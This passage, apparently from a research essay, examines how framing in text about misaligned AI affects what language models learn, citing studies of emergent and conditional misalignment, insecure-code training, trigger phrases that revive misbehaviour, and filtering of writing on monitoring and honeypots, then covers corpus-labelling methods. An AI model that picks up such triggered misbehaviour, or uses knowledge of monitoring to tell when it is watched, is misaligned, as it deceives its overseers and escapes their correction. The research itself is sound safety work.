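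The effect was larger in bigger models, becoming noticeable at about 1 billion parameters, and stronger when a tag predicted reliability more consistently. It is hard to explain why, on questions that asked directly for the person's name, the model did even better with a third tag, which it had never seen before the second step, than with the reliable one. On that test, at least, the model may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to trust the reliable one. A developer would want a word like "suppose" to make a model discount text in this way.

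This fits with Slocum and colleagues' results if a marker works only after a model has learned what it predicts. Their disclaimers were new to the model, and nothing in the training showed that claims under such a disclaimer are useless elsewhere. By contrast, models have seen the word "suppose" millions of times, usually in texts that later drop the supposition, so they may well have learned to discount what follows it. The trouble with this explanation is that models have also seen the word "false" millions of times, yet the statements that Ed Sheeran's win never happened didn't help. A model may interpret a word correctly in a prompt without that word changing what the model learns in training.

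Two later experiments support the idea that training can give a marker its effect. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact inside a special tag. The model was then given new false facts in the tag and asked about them. The original model treated such a fact as its own knowledge in 9% of answers. This rose to 65% after training with 100 facts and 86% with 10,000. The tag in this experiment made the model believe more, and the facts tested were in the prompt instead of learned in training, but the result shows that a model can learn a general rule for handling whatever appears inside a marker.

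The other experiment measured behaviour. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, researchers midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents saying that AIs misbehave only in a context with a certain marker. A developer could use frame labels in this way. They then trained the model to give risky advice under that marker and tested it without the marker. It gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model given the same prompts but not the midtraining. The marker's wording had no effect by itself. Even with midtraining, prompts resembling the training prompts brought back some of the bad behaviour, and the benefit did not carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model.

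### A good reason for bad code

The clearest case of a frame changing what a model learns comes from the original work on emergent misalignment by Betley and colleagues (2025). They trained models on conversations in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes that the user didn't ask for and the assistant doesn't mention. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice.

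In another version, the assistant's answers were the same, but the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Models trained on these conversations did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that, given the user's reason, the assistant's answers can be explained without assuming bad intentions.

Owain Evans, who worked on these experiments, explained more fully in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that training changes the model's idea of the assistant it is playing. An assistant that secretly sabotages code but is otherwise kind and honest would be a very odd character, and one that hardly appears in the model's earlier training data. A generally malicious assistant is more familiar, so the model tends towards that. By the same reasoning, an assistant that writes faulty examples for a teacher is just being helpful,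 so the model doesn't need to change its character.

The educational reason had the same effect on behaviour as the instruction to pretend had on facts. Both explain why *the assistant* is producing the words, whereas a disclaimer on a document is only a comment on words that somebody else wrote. This may be why Slocum and colleagues found that disclaimers had much less effect than the instruction to pretend.

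The protection is also incomplete. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the training with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, then asked the models open questions, such as what they really think about women and men. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. When the researchers added a line about preparing materials for a class and another saying the request was for legitimate purposes only, the share of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%. A model trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same additions, so the wording alone wasn't responsible. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with 0.3%.

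Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. A frame can therefore keep bad behaviour out of ordinary conversations but also become the cue that triggers it.

A cue can also trigger the trained behaviour when it means something different from the frame. In a related experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on harmless biographical answers that together matched Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner. Models trained without a frame said they were Hitler in 31% of answers when asked for their name in the training format. New models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" mostly didn't call themselves Hitler without an instruction, but did so almost every time with the original one. They also often did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters",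 although the rates varied a lot between training runs. The models seem to have responded more to the words the two instructions share than to what the instructions meant.

If frames in documents work in a similar way, a model trained on many essays that begin "suppose an AI" might behave normally in most conversations but worse when a user opens with that phrase. Nobody has tested this. The change in behavior would be easy to miss, because standard test questions might not include such prompts.

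### Warnings that contain the thing they warn against

The educational request gives the assistant an excuse. A warning doesn't excuse anything, and the evidence on warnings is less encouraging. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on different kinds of text about insecure code. Enkhbayar then asked it for code that could easily contain a security hole and counted how often it did:

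| Text added in training | Outputs with insecure code |
|---|---|
| No further training | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code marked "do not use" | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws in prose, without code | 33.3% |
| Fiction and news that mention such flaws | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The warnings made no statistically significant difference. Every output from the model trained on warnings included the warning, so the model had learned to write the insecure code and the words "do not use" together. The outputs kept the frame in the sense that anyone reading them would see the warning, but a user who asked for working code would still have received an insecure program.

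The figures for prose and fiction are more relevant to AI-risk essays but less certain. All the percentages are consistent with a sample of 30 outputs per condition. If that was the sample size, the rise from 16.7% to 33.3% was from 5 outputs to 10, which could be chance. The experiment also used a small model and tested only code.

Penman describes a similar result from Mayne and colleagues. A model trained on examples of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden adopted the misbehaviour almost as often as a model trained on the same examples without labels. As with the insecure code, the labels marked the behaviour as wrong but included no innocent reason for it.

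These experiments measured behaviour, which is closer to what matters for safety than answers to a question about Ed Sheeran. But in both, the training text contained the bad behaviour itself. Insecure code is still insecure under a warning, and a model can copy it line by line. An essay that says "Suppose an AI lied to its operator about a safety inspection" mentions a lie but doesn't contain one to copy, so it is closer to Enkhbayar's prose descriptions than to the marked code.

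### What carries over to essays and satire

The experiments differ in where the frame stands and in whether the text includes any words or code from the AI. Texts about misaligned AI differ in the same ways, so some are closer to an existing experiment than others:

| Text | Where the frame is | Closest experiment | Likely effect of the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Agent-4 passage from *AI 2027*, with its preface | Before the passage | Disclaimers on false documents | Small |
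| The freight depot essay | In the sentences themselves | Prose descriptions of insecure code | Unknown, but the text has little to copy |
| A safety article that quotes a model's deceptive answer in full | Around the quotation | Code marked "do not use" | Small |
| A parody in an AI's own voice | In the tone, or on the website | Code marked "do not use" | Small |
| A conversation in which a user asks the assistant to play a rogue AI | In the user's request | The educational request and the instruction to pretend | Larger, but bad behaviour may return in similar prompts |

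The freight depot essay is the hardest to judge, because no experiment has tested a frame built into the grammar. Slocum and colleagues' documents stated their claims flatly under the disclaimer, whereas an essay like this one keeps using "would" and "could" after the opening "suppose". Penman wonders whether models neglect a disclaimer partly because it is so much shorter than the document. If so, models should be less likely to neglect the frame when an essay keeps its conditional verbs throughout than when it says "imagine" once and then switches to present-tense narration, as in some retellings of the paperclip maximiser.

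There is also some evidence that models represent hypotheticals internally. Slocum and colleagues trained a detector to separate true statements from planted falsehoods based on a model's internal activity. The detector relied partly on a pattern that responded to hypothetical scenarios. The model may therefore have stored the planted claims a little like suppositions, although the researchers warn that this doesn't show that the model disbelieved them.

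Even a model that understood every frame perfectly would learn something from a sincere essay about AI risk. If the freight depot essay argues that AIs with certain goals will usually lie, a careful human reader may well come to believe that, as the author intends, without believing that an AI actually lied at a depot. The word "suppose" marks only the incident as hypothetical, and the author states the general tendency outright. Self-fulfilling misalignment depends mainly on such tendencies, so the field for general claims about how AIs behave may predict the effect of an argument better than its frame does.

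A model trained on the satirical piece that mocks Desmond Hale for fearing a smart speaker would learn that such fears are exaggerated if it understood the joke, but might learn that smart speakers plot against their owners if it missed it. Whether the model understands the frame could therefore change which tendency it learns, not just how strongly, which makes satire a worse candidate than argument for a simple reduced weight. None of the experiments used satire, and the nearest evidence is gabeorosan's informal finding about naming a fiction author.

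The amount of text matters too. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models usually began to treat a false claim as true after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Few individual thought experiments appear in that many documents in a corpus, but the general idea that an AI might deceive its operators probably does.

To settle the question, researchers would need pairs of documents that differ only in frame. They could write 10,000 reports of AIs lying and 10,000 essays that present the same lies as hypothetical, train one model on each set, and train a third on neither. They would have to ask the models about particular events and about what AIs usually do, and give them tasks in which lying would help, because the results of one test don't predict the results of another. Some of those tasks should begin with the word "suppose", in case the models lie only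 in tasks framed that way.

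## Three ways to record framed texts, compared

Until somebody runs that experiment, coders have to choose between the same label, a reduced weight and a separate frame label without knowing how much a frame changes what a model learns.

A small invented corpus shows what difference the choice makes. All its texts are the same length:

- 40,000 depictions of misaligned AI (D)
- 60,000 framed texts (F)
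- 20,000 depictions of aligned AI, meaning AI that acts as its developers and users intend (A)

Suppose an analyst wants to know how much of this corpus portrays AI as misaligned. If each framed text counts as a fraction w of a depiction, the formula is:

misaligned share = (D + wF) / (D + wF + A)

| w | Calculation | Misaligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 / 120,000 | 83% |
| 0.3 | 58,000 / 78,000 | 74% |
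| 0 | 40,000 / 60,000 | 67% |

The same texts can therefore be two-thirds misaligned or five-sixths misaligned, depending on how the analyst counts the essays.

### The same label as a depiction

With this option, the coder records only "deceives" for both the freight depot essay and the news report. The analyst then counts 100,000 misaligned texts and 20,000 aligned ones, which is equivalent to setting w = 1 in the formula.

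This makes sense if a model learns as much from a description of some behaviour as from an example of it. Models can sometimes learn a behaviour from descriptions alone. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model on descriptions of a chatbot that answers in German. The model could then answer in German when playing that chatbot, even though the prompt didn't mention German and the model had seen no examples of the chatbot's answers. But those descriptions stated as fact what one particular chatbot does, so the experiment supports treating "AIs lie to their operators" like a depiction more than it supports treating "suppose an AI lied" like one.

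This option takes little work, and it suits projects where missing a text is worse than catching too many. Tice and colleagues used a blocklist of this kind, which flagged any document that mentioned MIRI or Redwood Research, two organisations that work on AI safety, just as it flagged any that mentioned HAL 9000. They say a rule-based filter this simple is probably unsuitable for training models that people will use.

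Labels that don't record the frame are hard to reuse for other questions. An analyst who thinks 83% is too high can't calculate a lower figure without rereading the texts. A developer who filters by these labels removes both warnings and stories. Researchers also can't use the labels to select essays for training one model and stories for training another, so a coder who assumes that frames don't matter makes that assumption harder to test.

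### A reduced weight

Here the coder writes "deceives" and adds a number such as 0.3. This assumes that a model learns the same thing from a framed text as from a depiction, but less of it. One number per text is easy to store and suits software that has no place for a second label.

Choosing w is difficult because nobody has established a value for it, and the 0.3 here is invented. The experiment with matched reports and essays could supply a value. Suppose the model misbehaves in 30% of tests when trained on neither set, 40% when trained on the reports and 33% when trained on the essays. The essays raised the rate by 3 percentage points and the reports by 10, so w would be 0.3.

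That value might not hold for a different test, a larger model or text added at a different stage of training. It could even fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the model trained on essays misbehaved in only 28% of tests, w would be −0.2. This is plausible, since OpenAI's researchers suggested that any text about alignment might make good behaviour easier to learn later.

A weight also hides information. Suppose a coder used w = 0.3 and kept only the weighted total of 58,000 misaligned texts, alongside the 20,000 aligned ones. Two quite different corpora fit that total:

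| Depictions | Framed texts | Share at w = 0.3 | Share at w = 1 | Share at w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 60,000 | 74% | 83% | 67% |
| 52,000 | 20,000 | 74% | 78% | 72% |

An analyst who later prefers another value of w can't tell which row to use.

Keeping the weight of each text is better, but only partly solves the problem. If every framed text has the weight 0.3 and no other text does, the analyst can use the weight as a frame label to pick out the framed texts. This no longer works if the coder also gives 0.3 to a remark that three readers in ten found ironic. In either case, the analyst can't tell from the weight whether a text was a warning or a joke.

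### Counting, sampling and the training loss

"A weight of 0.3" can also mean different things. An analyst may use it when counting texts, as in the formula. A developer may use it when sampling texts for training, or may apply it to the training loss, the prediction error that training tries to reduce.

| Where w = 0.3 applies | What happens to the 60,000 framed texts |
|---|---|
| Counting | The model trains on all of them at full strength, and the analyst counts them as 18,000. |
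| Sampling | The model trains on about 18,000 of them and never sees the rest. |
| Training loss | The model trains on all of them, but each counts for 30% as much when training adjusts the model. |

Sampling and loss weighting reduce the total influence of the essays by about the same amount, but they affect the model's knowledge differently. If only one essay explains a way of checking an AI's work, sampling will probably drop that essay. Loss weighting keeps it, though the model may learn the method less well.

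Mixing up these uses can lead an analyst to apply a weight twice. If a developer has already used a weight of 0.3 to sample the essays down to 18,000, multiplying by 0.3 again cuts the count to 5,400. A dataset should therefore include a note on where its weights apply and whether anyone has already applied them.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested loss weighting on other kinds of unwanted text, such as insults. They trained small models with 124 million parameters, scored each sentence or line of the training data for how acceptable it was, and multiplied its loss by exp(R/β), where R is the score and β is a setting the researchers choose. A score of 0 gives a weight of 1, and with β at 0.83, a score of −1 gives a weight of about 0.3.

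The researchers had no theory for choosing β, so they tried several settings and picked the one that best combined a low rate of unwanted text with similarity to GPT-3, a much larger model they used as a rough standard of ability. A developer could choose a training weight for safety essays in the same way. But this would find the most useful weight for training, and there is no reason it should equal the w in the formula, which represents how much a framed text affects a model compared with a depiction.

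### A separate frame label

With the third option, the coder writes "deceives" in one field and "supposed, warning" in another. This record doesn't depend on how models learn. An analyst can count the 40,000 depictions and 60,000 framed texts separately, then calculate the share for w = 1, w = 0.3, w = 0 or any value that a later experiment supports. The analyst can also give warnings and jokes different weights, which would make sense if models often fail to recognise jokes.

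Analysts can publish a range instead of choosing a weight. The misaligned share rises steadily with w, from 67% at w = 0 to 83% at w = 1, and an analyst can report both limits. Calculating them before debating w lets analysts see how much the choice matters. If the corpus had only 5,000 framed texts, the limits would be 67% and 69%, and the choice would make little difference.

Frame labels can also expose a bias in the formula. It counts essays about misaligned AI but leaves out essays about well-behaved AI, such as one that begins "Suppose an AI found a crack in the dam and told the engineers at once." Suppose the corpus also contains 30,000 of these, and the analyst gives them the same weight as the other essays:

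| w | Misaligned | Aligned | Misaligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 58,000 | 29,000 | 67% |
| 0 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 67% |

The weight no longer makes any difference, because the essays and the depictions both have two misaligned texts for every aligned one. The 83% came from counting discussion on one side only. A real corpus is unlikely to have the same ratio in both groups, so coders should also record frames for text about aligned AI to let analysts check.

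Coders need more time for each passage when they add the extra label, and they will disagree about some frames. A developer still has to decide what to do with the essays, and anybody who ignores the second field will again treat essays as depictions. Coders also still need the two extra fields for general claims and named models.

### The closest precedent

Mendu and colleagues drew a similar distinction for web pages, separating Topical pages, which discuss a harm, from Toxic pages, which promote it. They began with a million random pages and used a deliberately broad prompt to find about 50,000 that might involve a harm. From these they built a test set of 491 pages, including some unrelated ones for variety. Two experts independently labelled every page in the set and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. People with experience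 and written guidelines can therefore draw this kind of distinction fairly consistently.

The researchers then had GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI model, label three million pages from three web corpora. Common Crawl is a largely raw collection, while C4 and FineWeb are filtered ones:

| Corpus | Topical | Toxic | Topical as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 3.4% | 4.1% | 45% |
| C4 | 6.8% | 2.1% | 76% |
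| FineWeb | 10.6% | 3.9% | 73% |

In the two filtered corpora, pages that discuss harm outnumber pages that promote it by about three to one. An analyst who gave both the same label would mostly be counting discussion. Nobody has published equivalent figures for text about AI, but if the pattern is similar, the choice of recording method will matter a lot.

The experts agreed with 87% of the model's Toxic labels in the test set, and the model found 79% of the pages that they considered Toxic. For hate and violence, these figures were only 73% and 61%. Pages that only report harm caused errors here too, and news about an AI that deceived somebody would probably do the same.

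A prompt that works with one model may fail with another. With the same instructions, Gemma 2 27B found only 23% of the Toxic pages. A project that switches to a cheaper model halfway through should test it on hand-labelled pages first. Mendu and colleagues instead cut costs by training a 149-million-parameter classifier on labels from GPT-4 Omni. It matched those labels fairly well overall, but it too did poorly on hate and violence.

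They also tested how six open models continue passages of each kind. The result was Toxic 76% of the time after a Toxic opening and 12% after a Safe or Topical one. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. For Toxic openings, the researchers labelled the opening and the continuation together, so the opening itself could make the result Toxic. The gap therefore overstates how strongly models respond to the difference between promoting harm and discussing it. The test also measures how models respond to a prompt, which may differ from what they learn in training. Mendu and colleagues left training a model on the sorted pages for future work.

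Their work is therefore good evidence that coders can separate discussion from promotion on a large scale. A project on AI texts would need different classes, but it could use the same method of a broad search followed by careful labelling.

### What a developer can do with frame labels

The simplest use of frame labels is to decide which texts to keep. A developer can remove stories in which AIs deceive people and keep the essays that warn about it. A developer who wants fewer essays can include only a sample of them or reduce their weight in the loss, and can change that decision for the next model without having anyone reread the texts.

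A developer can also mark the texts, a method Korbak and colleagues tested as conditional training. They put one of two markers before each sentence or line, depending on whether its score was above or below a threshold. The model learned what kind of text follows each marker, and the researchers then had it write after the marker for acceptable text. A classifier gave its output an average toxicity probability of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same data in the ordinary way.

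Korbak's team also trained models to avoid revealing personal information and to follow a style guide for code. Across all three tasks, conditional training was the only method that no other method beat on both unwanted output and similarity to GPT-3, though filtering produced less unwanted output in the code task. So the model could learn from the bad text without imitating it, which is what a developer would want when training a model on an essay about deception.

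In the experiment, markers worked much better on single sentences than on whole documents, which is another reason for coders to label passages. Introducing the markers only in later training reduced toxicity much less than using them from the start. Maini and colleagues similarly found that a model taught their tag for unsafe text only in finetuning easily lost the connection between the tag and such text after further training on harmless data. A developer who wants to mark frames should therefore have the labels ready before pretraining.

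While their model writes, the search procedure favours continuations that the tag is unlikely to follow. Combining all their methods, including filtering, rewriting and examples of refusals, reduced the share of successful attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) studies the same methods and varies when they begin during pretraining.

It is less clear how well this would work for frames. Developers never want the model to write insults, so they can avoid the marker for bad text. But an assistant should be able to answer people who ask what would happen if an AI lied, which requires writing hypotheticals. The aim would be for the model to connect a lie in a safety essay with the marker and not with its own conduct. Nobody has tested this on safety essays, and the marker might become a cue that brings the bad behaviour back, as the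 educational request did in the experiments on insecure code.

Rewriting goes further. Maini and colleagues told a model to add explanations and to make each sentence safe even when read by itself. The second instruction would help with thought experiments that use "suppose" once and then switch to plain narration. In the earlier passage about a dam, the sentence "It tells nobody, because the engineers would drain the reservoir" could become "In this imagined case, the AI would tell nobody, because the engineers would drain the reservoir." The sentence would then still be marked as hypothetical even if training software cut the passage in half.

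Rewriting a text with a model can also remove its frame. If a model dramatised the freight depot essay, as Maini and colleagues had a model do with the Duluth postcard page, it might produce a story in which an AI actually lies to a supervisor. Because this would turn a framed text into a depiction, coders have to label rewritten passages again.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) instead proposes inserting safety reflections into the text at regular intervals during pretraining. It argues that even a corpus with no unsafe text wouldn't be enough, because a model can combine harmless things it has learned into unsafe behaviour. In the depot example, a model trained on no text about a lying AI would still have learned about lying and about AI. A developer could use frame labels to decide where reflections belong, since an essay that already warns against deception hardly needs another warning. But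 the reflections resemble the disclaimers that did little to stop models from treating planted facts as true, so they may not work on every kind of text.

### Whether developers should remove safety writing

Frame labels make it easy to remove safety essays, and some people who write about AI safety want developers to do this on a large scale. They point out that assistants are trained to see themselves as AIs and that safety writing contains unusually many AIs that scheme against people. Changing the training data is also cheap compared with many other precautions. *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise* credits Turner with proposing both removing such text and adding more positive text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) mentions reducing "self-fulfilling" misalignment stories in training data as a possible use of filtering. The paper is mainly about removing dangerous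 capabilities and only hypothesises that its results extend to misalignment.

Labelling these texts is different from asking people to stop writing them. *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website of a book about AI risk, argues that any plan for AI that depends on nobody criticising it online is a bad plan.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls removing "AI doom" data a simple way to counter self-fulfilling misalignment, but warns that it may make models less capable. The loss could be especially serious in alignment research, where developers may need AI's help to keep up with rapid progress. A model that has never read about deceptive AI would be poor at helping researchers detect it.

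Tice and colleagues doubt that filtering is worth it. They added documents about well-behaved AIs to both filtered and unfiltered data and compared the share of misaligned choices on the article questions:

| When they added the aligned documents | Unfiltered, before post-training | Filtered, before post-training | Unfiltered, after | Filtered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | 9% | 4% | 13% | 16% |
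| Only in midtraining | 6% | 2% | 24% | 20% |
| Only after midtraining | 1% | 3% | 15% | 12% |

Filtering usually helped a little before post-training. Afterwards it helped in some cases and hurt in others, by 3 or 4 points. The researchers trained each version only once, so differences that small don't mean much. They conclude that the gains don't justify the complexity of filtering or the risk of losing useful data.

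The invented corpus roughly illustrates why adding text can do more than removing it. With w at 0.3, removing all 60,000 framed texts lowers the misaligned share from 74% to 67%. Adding 60,000 depictions of aligned AI instead lowers it to 42%. The share describes only the corpus and doesn't predict how a model will behave, but it shows that a developer gains little by removing essays if the stories stay.

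Some evidence suggests that filtering leaves a gap in a model's knowledge. Tice and colleagues gave their models a personality test that included questions about manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. Before post-training, the filtered model scored higher on these traits than the unfiltered one. Its answers were closer to random guessing, and the researchers think it had little idea of how an AI system should behave. They also note that their documents about good AIs often describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and rejects it. A model trained only on filtered data would rarely see anyone consider such a choice.

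Filtering did little harm to general ability. After post-training, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven standard tests and the unfiltered one 49%. The tests covered areas such as mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. None measured whether a model could help with alignment research, so Google DeepMind's main worry remains untested.

The two sides agree more about a narrower kind of text, which describes how people monitor and test AI. Tice and colleagues accept that developers may need to filter detailed discussions of how people monitor a model's reasoning, since a model could use them to infer when someone is watching. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* also mentions information about honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave that testers set up as traps. A frame label is little help in finding such text, because a technical article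 on monitoring may be a factual report with no misbehaving AI in it. Coders would need a separate field for the article's subject.

Training two models might satisfy both sides. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests keeping a variant for alignment research under stronger safety measures. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests something similar for dangerous knowledge, with a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. Pretraining two large models would be very expensive. A developer could save money by pretraining one filtered model and adding the safety writing to a copy later. But in Tice and colleagues' experiments, documents about misaligned AI had their largest effect when they were added late in training, so the copy that most needs to be trustworthy might be the most affected.

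On present evidence, a developer who can add good documents about aligned AI has little reason to remove all safety essays. That evidence comes from small models that can't do alignment research, so the conclusion could change. A developer who has kept frame labels can then act on new results without relabelling the corpus.

### Which record suits which purpose

| Purpose | Best record | Why |
|---|---|---|
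| Removing every mention of AI misbehaviour to study the total effect | Same label as a depiction | The coder doesn't need the frame, and missing a text is worse than removing too many. |
| Describing how a corpus portrays AI | Frame label | Readers can see depictions and discussion separately. |
| Publishing a single misaligned share | Frame label, with w stated | Other analysts can recalculate the figure with a different w. |
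| Using software that accepts only one number per text | Reduced weight, with the frame labels stored elsewhere | The developer can replace the number when better evidence appears. |
| Training on fewer framed texts | Frame label | The developer can set and change the sampling rate or loss weight for each frame. |
| Marking or rewriting texts | Frame label for each passage | Markers work better on short stretches of text, and a rewriter needs to know which frame to preserve. |
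| Removing stories about deceptive AIs but keeping warnings | Frame label | The behaviour label is "deceives" for both. |
| Testing whether frames change what models learn | Frame label | Researchers need groups of texts that describe the same behaviour in different frames. |
| Removing details of monitoring and safety tests | A label for the subject | Such texts may not describe any misbehaviour. |

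## How to check the labels and correct the counts

Frame labels are only useful if most of them are right. People can label a few hundred passages by hand, but a model will have to label the rest of the corpus, so a team has to check both. The order is:

1. Draw a sample with plenty of hard cases.
2. Have at least two people label it independently.
3. Calculate how well they agree on behaviour and on frame, separately.
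4. Rewrite the rules that caused disagreement, and try them on new passages.
5. Test the model that will label the rest.

### Drawing the sample

A random sample may contain hardly any satire or present-tense thought experiments, so it reveals little about how coders label them. A team can find more by searching for words such as "imagine" and "myth", for quotation marks, and for retellings of well-known cases like the rogue drone. The team should record how many texts in the corpus each selected text represents, because it can't correct the counts later without that number.

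The team should also set part of the sample aside for testing the model, and keep all copies of a text in the same part. Splitting copies between training and test data can inflate the scores, as Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) show in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*. They examined 500 comments in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, which had been labelled for misogyny but contained only 150 distinct texts. When they split the comments at random, three simple classifiers scored about 1.00, a perfect score. When they kept all comments built on the same template together, the scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.93. Text about AI has the same problem, since many sites retold the drone story in nearly the same words.

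### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of passages on which two coders agree, but this can be misleading. If irony is rare, two coders who almost always answer "not ironic" will agree almost all the time, even if they never agree on which passages are ironic. Krippendorff's alpha allows for this by comparing the coders' disagreement with the amount that chance would produce:

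alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Suppose two coders answer two questions about the same 100 passages and disagree four times on each:

| | Is it a depiction? | Is it ironic? |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 48 | 2 |
| Both say no | 48 | 94 |
| They disagree | 4 | 4 |
| Observed disagreement | 4% | 4% |
| Expected disagreement | 50.3% | 7.7% |
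| Alpha | 0.92 | 0.48 |

The expected disagreement is the chance that two answers drawn at random from all 200 would differ. For irony, eight answers are "yes" (four from the passages where both coders said yes and four from the disagreements) and 192 are "no", so two random answers would differ 2 × 8 × 192 / (200 × 199) = 7.7% of the time. The coders disagreed 4% of the time, which is more than half the expected rate, so alpha is only 0.48. For depictions, there are 100 of each answer, so two random answers would differ about half the time.

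The coders made few errors on irony, but the low alpha still points to a real problem. Of the six passages that at least one coder labelled ironic, both coders gave that label to only two, so an analyst could trust the label "not ironic" here but not "ironic".

Alpha is also unstable with so few ironic passages. If both coders had called one of the four disputed passages ironic, alpha would have risen from 0.48 to 0.65. The team should therefore collect more examples of a rare frame before deciding that the rule for labelling it is bad.

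The same gap between percentage agreement and coefficients appears in real projects. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two annotators decided whether they would remove each of 500 web sentences. They agreed on 85%, but their Cohen's kappa, a similar coefficient for two coders, was 0.46. The researchers had picked many of the sentences because automatic filters disagreed on them, which probably lowered both figures.

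Social scientists often treat an alpha of at least 0.8 as reliable and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. Mendu and colleagues' experts reached 0.77 on harmful web pages, which supports only tentative conclusions by that standard.

A single alpha for combined labels such as "deceives, supposed" would not show whether coders disagree about the behaviour or the frame. If alpha is high for behaviour and low for frame, the coders agree on what the AI does but not on how the author presents it, so the frame rules need revising. If alpha is low for behaviour and high for frame, two behaviour labels probably overlap. Coders also have to agree where each passage begins and ends before anyone calculates alpha, because it compares labels given to the same unit.

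To revise the rules, the team can list the labels the coders confused most often. If one coder often chose "supposed" where the other chose "told as fiction", the codebook needs another example near the border between the two. The coders should then label new passages, since agreement on passages they have already discussed may only show that they remember the discussion. Some disagreement about irony will remain no matter how good the rules are.

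### Taking mention for use

The likeliest error is to treat a text that mentions a claim as though its author were making it. Gligorić and colleagues carried out the main study of this error. They collected pairs of harmful posts and opposing replies, and gave language models two tasks: to say whether a post used or mentioned the harmful language, and to say whether the post was itself hateful or misinformation. GPT-4 made the fewest errors on average:

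| GPT-4's errors | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Took a mention for a use | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Took a use for a mention | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| Flagged an opposing reply as harmful | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| Did so after a prompt explained the distinction | 1.6% | 4.2% |

On the first task, GPT-4 erred about five times as often in one direction as in the other, so its errors wouldn't cancel out in a count. If a model made the same kind of errors on AI safety essays, it would count too many depictions of misaligned AI.

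GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it had mistaken mention for use, compared with 4.5% of those it had read correctly. This doesn't prove that the first error caused the second, because a confusingly written reply could cause both errors.

The experiment with prompts is better evidence. The researchers gave GPT-4 definitions and examples of use and mention, and told it to reason step by step. Its false flags fell by 83% for hate speech and 59% for misinformation. It also missed slightly more of the harmful posts, finding 77.6% of the hateful ones instead of 80.0%. The definitions and the examples each helped on their own.

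Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25.0% of those with quotation marks and 9.8% of those without, perhaps because people quote the most extreme wording. It also made more errors on replies with words such as "vaccine" and "mRNA", and fewer on replies that openly called something "fake" or "lying". If the pattern holds for text about AI, a model will more often misread an essay that repeats a claim about scheming machines and then calmly rejects it than one that rejects it angrily.

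### How newer models do

In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four current models on the short test passages of *HateCheck* (2020) for *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026). *HateCheck* had shown that earlier classifiers reacted too strongly to keywords and did badly on replies opposing hate. For all four models, the average of accuracy on hateful passages and accuracy on harmless ones was above 0.95. But MiniMax M3.1 Flash labelled as hateful 27 of the 173 passages (16%) that quoted hate in order to challenge it.

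The model's explanations often identified the words as a quotation but still treated them as objectionable, so the model apparently detected the quotation and gave it no weight. A coder could try to fix this with a clearer instruction. Asking the model for its confidence would be less helpful for finding such errors, because it reported a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its wrong answers.

Clearer instructions don't always work, though. Two of the models Wang and Song tested missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic didn't significantly improve either model. The definition didn't list immigration status, and one model then missed more hate against immigrants than before. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) found that definitions of reclaimed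 slurs, which are insults that a group has adopted for itself, changed how models justified their decisions more than the decisions themselves, although it tested older models such as GPT-4o.

Gligorić and colleagues' most successful prompt included more than a definition, which may be why it did best. A prompt for labelling frames should therefore include worked examples. It should also name every frame in the codebook, in case the model treats an unlisted frame as excluded.

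Models do worse when the text reports what somebody else believes. *Zero-Shot Belief* scored models from early 2025 on finding events in news text and identifying who was committed to them. The best scores out of 100 were 78.9 for the author's own beliefs and 25.3 for those of other people in the text. Most errors behind the second score came from naming the wrong person or picking out the wrong events. But the model also marked some events as true or probable when nobody had committed to them, such as the purchase in "Mary offered to buy an apple". Newer models may well do better, but a team should include sentences like "The company said that its model had lied" in its test.

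### When the error creates a trend

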